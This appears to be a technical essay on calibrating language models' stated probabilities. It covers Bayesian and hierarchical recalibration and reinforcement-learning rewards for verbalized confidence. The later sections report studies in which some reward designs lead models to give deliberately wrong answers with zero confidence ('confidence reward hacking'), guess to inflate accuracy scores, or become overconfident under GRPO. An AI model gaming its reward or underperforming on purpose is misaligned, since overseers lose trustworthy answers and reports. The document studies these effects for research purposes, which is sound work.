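The approach treats the first number a system produces as a measurement. The system should then report the probability of the event given that number and its own record.

Decision analysts developed this idea in the 1970s for people who consult experts. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, described how a decision maker can use Bayes' theorem to update her opinion using an expert's. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that when a single calibrated expert gives probabilities for a continuous quantity, she should multiply them by her own prior and rescale the result. If she applied the same rule to a yes-or-no event that both of them rate at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

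*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that this rule cannot account for dependence between the two opinions. If both people read the same newspaper, the rule reaches 94% by counting one report twice. The problem is worse for a system that checks itself, because both opinions come from the same training. The system should use its record to correct the first number, not as a second opinion about the event.

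Lindley, Tversky and Brown compare the human mind to a measuring instrument in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978). In their model, a fallible subject states probabilities and a coherent investigator treats them as data. The investigator can be another person or the subject in a more reflective mood.

The investigator has to know what the subject tends to say when an event is going to happen and when it isn't. Suppose her stated log-odds average m₁ in the first case and m₀ in the second, and follow a normal distribution with variance v around each average. Bayes' theorem then gives

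log-odds of the event = prior log-odds − (m₁² − m₀²)/(2v) + ((m₁ − m₀)/v) × stated log-odds

This is a straight line in the stated log-odds, the same form as Platt scaling. In one of Lindley and colleagues' examples, the event starts at even odds, the averages are 1 and −1, and v is 1.25. The slope is 1.6, so the investigator revises a stated 82% to 92%. If the subject's statements were noisier, with v equal to 4, the slope would be 0.5 and 82% would become 68%.

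Lindley and colleagues also distinguish between what the subject believes and how likely the event is. In another example, the subject gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 30% chance. Their best estimate of her underlying belief is 65%, but the investigator's probability for the event is 77%, because she would be much more likely to give those answers if the event were going to happen. The 65% estimate assumes that she has a coherent belief behind her answers, which is doubtful for language models because they often contradict themselves. The investigator's probability can be estimated directly from past answers and outcomes, without that assumption.

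*Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (Harrison, 1977) argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never see two events as independent. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to each of two unrelated answers, one about the height of the Eiffel Tower and the other about the freezing point of mercury. It assigns equal probability to two possible accuracy rates for its 80% answers, 90% and 70%. If the first answer turns out to be wrong, the lower rate becomes three times as likely as the higher one, and the probability that the second answer is right falls to 75% because the same system rated both.

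If the system treats its first number as a measurement, the corrected number is its only probability, which largely answers Dawid's objection that recalibration gives one event two probabilities.

However, the first-pass probabilities must keep the same meaning over time. If the first pass also reads the record, its 80% may already include a correction that its earlier 80% forecasts did not. Using the record only in the correction step is safer. Even then, Dawid's theorem applies to the corrected probabilities if they are coherent.

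### The model in full

A single straight line may not suit every subject, and fitting a separate line for each takes a lot of data. A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It has three levels.

The first level describes individual predictions. If x is the log-odds the system first produced for an event in domain d, then

log-odds of the event = a_d + b_d × x

The intercept a_d and slope b_d are the domain's own correction. A calibrated domain has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

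The second level describes how the domains vary:

(a_d, b_d) ~ Normal(mean (α, β), covariance Σ)

Here α and β are the average intercept and slope across domains. The covariance Σ describes how much the intercepts and slopes vary and how they are correlated. If domains with low intercepts also tend to have low slopes, the system can use evidence about a domain's intercept to help estimate its slope, and vice versa.

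The third level contains the priors for α, β and Σ. A designer might center α on 0 and β on 1, so the system assumes it is roughly calibrated until outcomes provide evidence against this. She also has to specify how much she expects domains to differ.

The system learns all three levels together. Outcomes in each domain help to estimate the averages and the spread, which in turn affect the estimate for every domain. For the slope alone, the result is roughly a weighted average:

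estimated slope = w × domain's own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the spread of true slopes between domains and s is the standard error of the slope measured in this domain. Suppose the average slope is 0.6 and τ is 0.2. A new domain has a measured slope of 1.0, but with so few outcomes that its standard error is 0.4. The weight w is 0.2, and the estimate is 0.68. With enough outcomes to reduce the standard error to 0.1, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 0.92.

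Statisticians call this partial pooling. If τ is 0, all domains share one correction, and if τ is very large, each domain's correction is estimated almost independently. The data help determine where τ should fall between these extremes.

The model can also correct probabilities in a domain with no observed outcomes. Suppose the intercept is 0 and the system's initial probability is 99%. The average slope of 0.6 lowers this to 94%. But the new domain's slope might well be 0.4 or 0.8, and averaging the probability over the possible slopes gives about 92%. Averaging this way matters most for extreme probabilities, where a small error in the slope changes the odds a great deal.

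### A worked example with one probability level

The same idea is easier to follow using only events the system first rated at 80%. Suppose such events happen 74% of the time on average across domains, and the rate varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The Beta(37, 13) distribution has this mean (37/50) and about this standard deviation. To update it, the system adds 1 to the first number for each event that happens and 1 to the second for each event that doesn't.

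If 5 of the first 10 such events in a new domain happen, the estimate becomes (37 + 5)/(50 + 10) = 42/60, or 70%. If 100 of the first 200 happen, it becomes 137/250, or about 55%.

The 50 in the denominator reflects how similar the domains are, not the number of outcomes in the log, which could be in the thousands. If the domains' rates varied by 13 points instead of 6, the starting distribution would be about Beta(7.4, 2.6), and 5 out of 10 would lower the estimate to 62%.

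The table compares partial pooling with the alternatives. The typical error is the root mean square difference between a domain's estimated and true rates, assuming true rates follow a Beta(37, 13) distribution.

| Method | Estimate after 5 of 10 | Typical error with 10 outcomes | Estimate after 100 of 200 | Typical error with 200 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 8.6 points | 80% | 8.6 points |
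| Average of other domains | 74% | 6.1 points | 74% | 6.1 points |
| New domain alone | 50% | 13.7 points | 50% | 3.1 points |
| Partial pooling | 70% | 5.6 points | 55% | 2.7 points |

With ten outcomes, a correction based on the new domain alone is worse than no correction. The domain's own record does better than the uncorrected 80% only after about 26 outcomes, and better than the average of the other domains only after 50. Partial pooling has the lowest error in both cases, but it must, because this calculation assumes the system knows the true distribution of domains.

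Partial pooling can make calibration worse in an individual domain. Suppose the system is perfectly calibrated in a new domain, and 8 of the first 10 events it rates at 80% happen. Partial pooling lowers the estimate for such events to 75%, and the estimate is still 78.8% after 160 of 200 have happened. Pooling improves calibration on average across domains, so anyone who cares about one particular domain should check it separately.

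### Checking whether the model fits

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the record. The system draws parameter values from their posterior distribution, uses them to simulate outcomes for the predictions it made, and repeats this thousands of times. It then compares some feature of the simulated records with the same feature of the real record. If the real record is unlike nearly all the simulated ones in this respect, the model doesn't capture that feature well.

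Whether a check reveals a problem depends on which feature it compares. In the example with 100 successes out of 200, the fitted model would produce about 110 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so the total looks unremarkable. But suppose 62 of the successes came in the first hundred predictions and only 38 in the second. The two halves differ by 24, while the simulated halves would typically differ by about 7. The model assumes a constant rate, and this comparison suggests that the rate has fallen.

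A posterior predictive check is lenient because it tests a model on the data used to fit it. Before being fitted to outcomes from the new domain, the model would have predicted about 148 successes out of 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. The actual total is 3.5 standard deviations below that prediction, but only about one standard deviation below the model's prediction after fitting. A stricter check leaves out one domain at a time, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the missing one. In this example, it would have shown that the new domain is unlike the others.

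The designer could then replace the normal or Beta distribution at the second level with one that allows for occasional extreme domains. This model pulls a domain's estimate less strongly towards the average once there is enough evidence that the domain is unusual.

The corrected probabilities may still be miscalibrated within some groups even if the model passes these checks, because each check detects only the kinds of misfit it was designed to detect.

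### Error rates that change

The model so far assumes that each domain's correction stays the same. A simple way to relax this is to let the intercept drift:

a_d at time t = a_d at time t − 1 + a random change

The slope can drift in the same way. The system starts each period with its previous estimate but widens the uncertainty around it, so new outcomes shift the estimate more.

The Beta version can approximate this by shrinking its counts. After 100 successes in 200, the distribution is Beta(137, 113). If only 30 of the next 100 events happen, the estimate falls to 167/350, or 48%. If the system halves both counts before adding the new outcomes, the estimate falls further, to 98.5/225, or 44%. Halving the counts helps if the rate has really changed, but makes the estimate noisier if it hasn't.

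A hierarchical model can also account for a change that affects all domains. When a developer replaces the underlying language model, the correction needed in every domain may shift. The designer can add a shared term for this shift to every domain's intercept, so that sports results from the first week after the replacement help correct forecasts of elections a year away. This works only if the shift is similar in both domains, which nobody can confirm until the elections are over.

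### Tempered updating

If a model is wrong, a large record can make the system far too sure of a bad correction. Tempered updating slows learning by raising the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes under each hypothesis, to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and with η = 0 the system learns nothing. In the Beta example, η = 0.2 makes the 200 outcomes count as 40, so the estimate is (37 + 20)/(50 + 40), or 63%, instead of 55%.

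This would be reasonable if the outcomes depended on one another. A correlation of only 0.02 between every pair would make 200 outcomes worth about 40 independent ones, by the formula for correlated forecasts given earlier. But if the outcomes are independent and the true rate is 50%, tempering leaves the estimate 13 points too high instead of 5. The system can choose η by testing which value best predicts later outcomes under a proper scoring rule.

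Tempering doesn't repair the model. If a system is overconfident at 1% and 99% but underconfident at 30% and 70%, no straight line can correct all four errors, whatever the value of η, because the first two require a slope below 1 and the other two a slope above 1. Tempering also departs from Bayes' theorem unless it stands in for a dependence that the model left out. If the log records which predictions depend on the same event, adding a level for events and updating without tempering is better.

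### Evidence from language models

There is little evidence so far that hierarchical correction improves language models' probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* provides the most direct test, comparing ordinary Platt scaling with a hierarchical version on ForecastBench, which draws questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and data series. The hierarchical version fits one slope and one intercept to all the questions and adds a separate offset for each source, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. The penalty acts much like the second level of the full hierarchical Bayesian model, but all sources share one slope, and the method doesn't average over uncertainty in the correction.

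The study measures accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Preliminary results for the language model Kimi K2.5 showed gains.

| Correction | Gain with the crowd's forecast in the prompt | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Hierarchical version | 0.98 | 1.80 |

The hierarchical version scored only about 0.3 points higher than ordinary Platt scaling. At an index of 70, that would lower the Brier score by about 0.002. The study found no statistically clear overall gain from calibration for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it doesn't rule out gains for other models or for some kinds of question.

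The same study also tested moving a forecast towards 50% when repeated runs disagreed. The best strength for this adjustment, chosen on held-out questions, was zero. This result came from one model, but it suggests that disagreement between runs doesn't always call for a more cautious forecast.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows where partial pooling might help. It fitted a separate slope and intercept for each of three biological domains, without pooling. The benefits were uneven, and the models' corrected Brier scores ranged from 0.203 to 0.245 in Tahoe, the hardest domain, and from 0.165 to 0.209 in DepMap. The procedure needs past outcomes from the same domain, so it can't be used for a new laboratory test that has none. A hierarchical model could provide a starting correction for such a test, though three domains are too few to show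 how much a fourth might differ.

Other recent work uses the same structure for related purposes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combines forecasts from several sources, and its comparison methods include a hierarchical logistic model whose intercepts and slopes vary between groups of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a hierarchical Beta model to estimate how reliable a language model is in different subdomains, not whether its stated probabilities match the outcomes.

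In *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi let each human expert's bias vary with the true value of the quantity and with the expert's background. Their model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, which could capture the mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence that a single slope cannot. But a more flexible curve needs more data or stronger assumptions.

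### Who checks the top level

The third level has its own prior, and a critic can ask what justifies it. A designer could add a fourth level to learn that prior, but the fourth level would need a prior too. Lindley and colleagues accept that this is an infinite regress. If the investigator's probabilities might also be incoherent, someone has to reconcile those first, and the process can end only if someone assumes coherence at some stage.

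Each extra level also has much less data. A system may have 10,000 outcomes but only 20 domains, and perhaps three broad types of domain. The averages at the second level may be well estimated while the spread between domains remains uncertain. Even if each domain's true rate were known exactly, a 95% interval for the spread based on three domains would run from about half to six times the estimate. With 20 domains, it would run from about 0.76 to 1.5 times the estimate.

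The choice of prior for the spread can therefore matter a lot. If the average rate is 74% and the spread is 13 points, 5 successes out of 10 give an estimate of 62%. If the spread is 4 points, the estimate is 72%. With 100 successes out of 200, the two estimates are 51% and 59%. An imprecise model uses a set of priors and reports the resulting range of estimates. The range represents the uncertainty better, but anyone who needs a single probability still has to choose one.

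*Calibrating and Aggregating Expert Judgement* reports that Bayesian methods that treat human experts' opinions as data have been used less than simpler ways of pooling them, because the Bayesian methods are too sensitive to their inputs and hard to implement. Early versions ignored calibration and treated all experts as interchangeable, which often produced very narrow, overconfident distributions. A hierarchical model of an AI system's own errors could become overconfident in the same way if it treated the system's repeated answers as independent evidence.

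At first sight, repeated answers seem to be an advantage of AI systems. Lindley and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure a person's belief repeatedly because she remembers her earlier answers, while a language model can start afresh each time. But *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) explains why more answers may not help. It asked language models from different companies to supply priors for statistical models, and described each answer as

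answer = truth + bias of that model + random variation

Drawing more answers removes the random variation but not the bias. With M models whose biases have a standard deviation of τ, the uncertainty can't fall below τ/√M. If τ is 6 points and M is 3, the floor is about 3.5 points, however many answers each model gives. If all the models also share a bias, no method that uses only their answers can detect or remove it. Rewording the question helped little, because errors were as strongly correlated across different wordings as across repeated answers to the same wording.

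A record of resolved predictions is more useful than any number of extra answers because known outcomes can reveal a shared bias. But the record comes from domains where outcomes arrive reasonably soon, and these may differ from the domains where the system most needs a correction. Partial pooling assumes that the system has no reason to expect a new domain to differ from the others in a particular direction before seeing that domain's outcomes. A system forecasting events in 2040 has such a reason if its overconfidence has tended to grow with the length of the forecast.

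The model can allow for known differences by making the average correction depend on features of the domain:

average slope = β + γ × length of forecast

If the log contains forecasts from one week to two years ahead, the system can estimate γ and extend the line to 2040. If the trend continues, the result will be better than treating all domains as alike, but no outcome in the log can confirm that it will continue. The uncertainty in the slope should grow with the distance from the data, which pulls extreme probabilities further towards 50%.

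The computation required is a weaker objection. The Beta version needs only addition, and the penalized version takes little more computation than ordinary Platt scaling. Fitting the full model usually requires simulation, but with 100 domains it has only about 205 parameters, far fewer than even a small language model. The developers can fit it overnight and store the results, so correcting a new forecast takes almost no time. Collecting outcomes is much more expensive, especially in domains where an expert has to decide whether each answer was right.

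## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

The corrections described so far adjust a system's initial probability. Developers can also train a language model to produce a better initial probability. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Whether the model learns to report doubt depends on what the program rewards.

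### Why ordinary rewards favor guessing

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model maximizes its reward by always guessing. If it also states a confidence, the reward is the same whether it says 10% or 99%, so training doesn't encourage it to report its uncertainty.

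*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the ordinary reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs, with one or both of those paragraphs removed from many of the questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The ECE fell because the model was right more often, not because it stated lower confidence. After training, it was wrong 37% of the time, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, the same results it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On six other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

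*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers create the same incentive when they compare finished models, because most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

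The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't have this problem because it uses the logarithmic score, which is proper. If the model gave too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so training tends to remove the error. But this calibration of word probabilities doesn't stop a model from making things up. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A good assistant would say that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues expect it to lose some of this calibration as a result. A drop in this calibration after post-training is therefore not always a fault. Post-training also raised OptimismBench scores in some model families and lowered them in others, so it doesn't always push probabilities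 the same way.

### Penalties for wrong answers

One remedy is to give 0 for abstaining and charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's probability of being correct, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is 3. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Giving a reward of t for abstaining and 0 for errors creates the same incentive.

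Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, points out that the best strategy is then always to answer only when the chance of being right is above the threshold, whatever the threshold is.

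Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. Telling them about a penalty of 1 improved every model's score under that penalty, and Grok 4 improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still too sure of their answers. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

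The same experiment shows how scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy this made all four models look worse, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the models picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

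*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that training with a fixed penalty λ for wrong answers teaches a model only one confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so its models learn to answer when they are more than 50% sure. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper instead trains a model to follow whatever target it receives, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for saying "I don't know". It finds that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

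When a model answers at a threshold of 75%, we learn only that its confidence is above 75%. Anyone who wants to combine the answer with other evidence needs the model's specific confidence level.

### Rewarding the number itself

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with each answer, and they subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

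p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the model states its true chance of being right, leaving p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.36 when it states 60% and about 0.24 when it states 95%.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before training, after training with the ordinary reward, and after training with the new one.

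| Measure | Before | Ordinary reward | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other datasets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. However, much of the gain on HotpotQA came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy could have reached about 0.24 by assigning 62% confidence to every answer. Only the remaining improvement, from about 0.24 to 0.21, required telling right answers from wrong ones.

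The new reward also improved calibration on mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy stayed at about 73%. Damani and colleagues tried a warm-up stage in which the model imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some earlier knowledge during the warm-up.

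The new prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. Without the analysis, the ECE of the model trained with that reward rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. On these datasets, the model's confidence in different answers to the same question also tended to add up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right. Even so, weighting repeated answers by their stated confidence gave better results than a majority vote.

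### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

Training confidence with the Brier penalty alone can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. A model that is 60% sure and says so has an expected reward of −0.24, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer raises the expected reward for the honest answer to 0.36, while the deliberate error still gets 0.

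Whether this repair works depends on the weights. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that is 40% sure has an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, which is worse than a deliberate error, which scores 0. The deliberate error is better at any confidence below 50%. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, the deliberate error is better below about 65%, even without doubling.

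Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. (They are not the group that studied self-consistent errors.) They let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their theorem amounts to three conditions for a safe reward:

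1. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
2. For every p, p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0.
3. At the lowest confidence, f is at least as large as g.

The first and second conditions together ensure that stating the true probability earns the highest average reward, because a small departure from it gains nothing on average. The third condition removes the incentive for deliberate errors. Since f can only rise and g can only fall as confidence increases, this condition ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward barely meets the third condition, because f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty counts double, f starts at −1 and g at 0, so the reward no longer meets it.

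Tan and colleagues also connect this reward to the penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a model plays Kalai and colleagues' game at every threshold at once, answering at thresholds below its stated confidence c and abstaining at those above it. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong one loses c², which is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove that other non-negative weights also give safe rewards, provided the total stays finite.

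They then trained three small models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
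| Correctness and logarithmic | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model got nearly every answer wrong. Doubling the penalty cut accuracy on HotpotQA by about half on hard questions and by a sixth on easy ones. This fits the theory, since the model has an incentive to fail only when it is unsure. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The theory doesn't fully predict how much accuracy falls, however. Doubling the penalty didn't change accuracy on Big-Math but reduced it to almost zero on DeepMath, and Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

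A reward can also fail the theoretical test without reducing accuracy. When the logarithmic term had about a fifth of its usual weight, accuracy stayed normal because the incentive to answer wrongly existed only at confidences below about 0.5%. Conversely, one theoretically safe reward cut accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems from 42% to 29%. The theory shows which behavior a reward favors, but not whether training will produce it.

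Safe rewards can differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that penalizing overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format.

### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and were nearly as likely to give high numbers for wrong answers as for right ones. The push that training gives to a particular number is, on average,

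how often the model says it × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on certain questions, but states 95% confidence 99% of the time and 40% confidence the other 1%. Under the Brier penalty, the push towards 40% is about 0.003. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. The model therefore learns most slowly when it is most consistently overconfident.

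Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few confidence values it used often, without learning which answers should get the lower ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on its own answers before reinforcement learning, with new confidence figures attached. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a figure halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average is still 60%. The training set contains the same number of examples for each figure, so the model sees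 the whole range. It learns the reasoning only from correct answers. They report that this improved both calibration and the ranking of answers by confidence for five reinforcement learning methods on 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

### Doubts about the reasoning and about rival answers

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound, in addition to its confidence in its answer. When the answer is correct, the reward falls if the two numbers differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls if the model stated high confidence in its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Compared with Damani and colleagues' reward, theirs lowered ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy on both.

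Lee and Lee also tested Damani and colleagues' reward on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It gave 52.1% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 59.5% for the ordinary reward. So training for calibration can reduce accuracy even when, in theory, the reward should not. Lee and Lee's own method recovered a little over half of the loss.

However, with the extra penalties, a model no longer earns the highest average reward by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model can choose both numbers freely, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the most by stating a confidence of about 48%. This incentive to state lower confidence may explain part of the improvement on unfamiliar subjects, where models tend to be overconfident. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on those subjects was 0.54 under both methods, so the second number didn't help it distinguish its right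 answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

A single confidence figure also leaves out the alternatives. If a model gives a diagnosis 60% confidence, a doctor would like to know whether the remaining 40% belongs to one rival diagnosis or is spread over twenty. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. When only one answer can be right, training treats confidences that add up to more than 100%, a form of incoherence, as a fault.

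On medical cases that allow several correct diagnoses, this model's lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, while three separate answers from a model trained to give one at a time contained 0.65. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the list-writing model did better on both measures. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for whole sets of answers.

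If the possible answers are known in advance, a model can give probabilities for all of them without writing any text. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe such a model, which decides which office should handle a court document. They train it by applying proper scoring rules directly to its output probabilities. This method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but less random variation. It also avoids the problem that Wang and colleagues found, because it doesn't depend on the model trying a number it rarely produces.

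### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Resolved forecasting questions are another source of training data, and Turtel and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to them in 2025. If the questions are yes-or-no, the Brier score is safe to use as the only reward, because the question fixes the event and the model supplies only a probability. If the model has to name what will happen, it could get a perfect score by naming something impossible and giving it 0%.

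A different problem comes from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division can reward overconfidence in forecasting, because all the responses are scored against the same outcome, whereas in mathematics some may be right and others wrong.

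Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The table shows the advantage of the 90% forecast over the 70% one.

| Outcome | Difference in Brier reward | Difference after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70% of cases) | +0.08 | +2 |
| It doesn't happen (30% of cases) | −0.32 | −2 |
| Average | −0.04 | +0.8 |

The Brier score correctly gives the 70% forecast a better average score than the 90% forecast. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes every win count as much as every loss. The 90% forecast wins more often, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec reported in 2025 that GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance. Tan and colleagues left out the division in their experiments.

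Forecasting outcomes are also noisy. If an event has a 60% chance, saying 60% instead of 70% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.10. It takes nearly 400 independent questions for the average advantage to reach two standard errors. The questions must concern events that the model didn't already know about. Otherwise the best forecast is close to 0 or 100%, and training teaches the model to be just as extreme about events it can't know.

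Learning to forecast doesn't guarantee calibration, either, as the overconfidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B shows.

### What trained confidence follows

A model that passes a calibration test after training may have learned to recognize its mistakes, or only something simpler that usually accompanies them. Yax and colleagues tested this with ten open models, which answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a probe, together with a small set of extra weights in the model, to predict that accuracy before the model answered. The training and test questions covered different topics, so a medical test might cover ophthalmology when the training questions did not.

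Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test questions was 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. The measurement changed along with the training, so some of the gain may come from reading activations with a probe instead of using the numbers the models wrote. An untrained probe couldn't serve as a baseline because it gives arbitrary numbers. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since ratings that are always 30 points too high can correlate perfectly with accuracy.

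Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. The earlier model gave Sydney a 95% chance of being Australia's capital. If three other options share the rest equally, its consistency is 0.82, but its accuracy is below 2%.

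On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

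The arithmetic topics were much more alike than the medical ones, so the arithmetic test questions were closer to the training questions. To see if this mattered, the researchers tested every model on all the subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every subject. As described earlier, individual questions showed the same shift from accuracy to consistency as they got further from the training questions.

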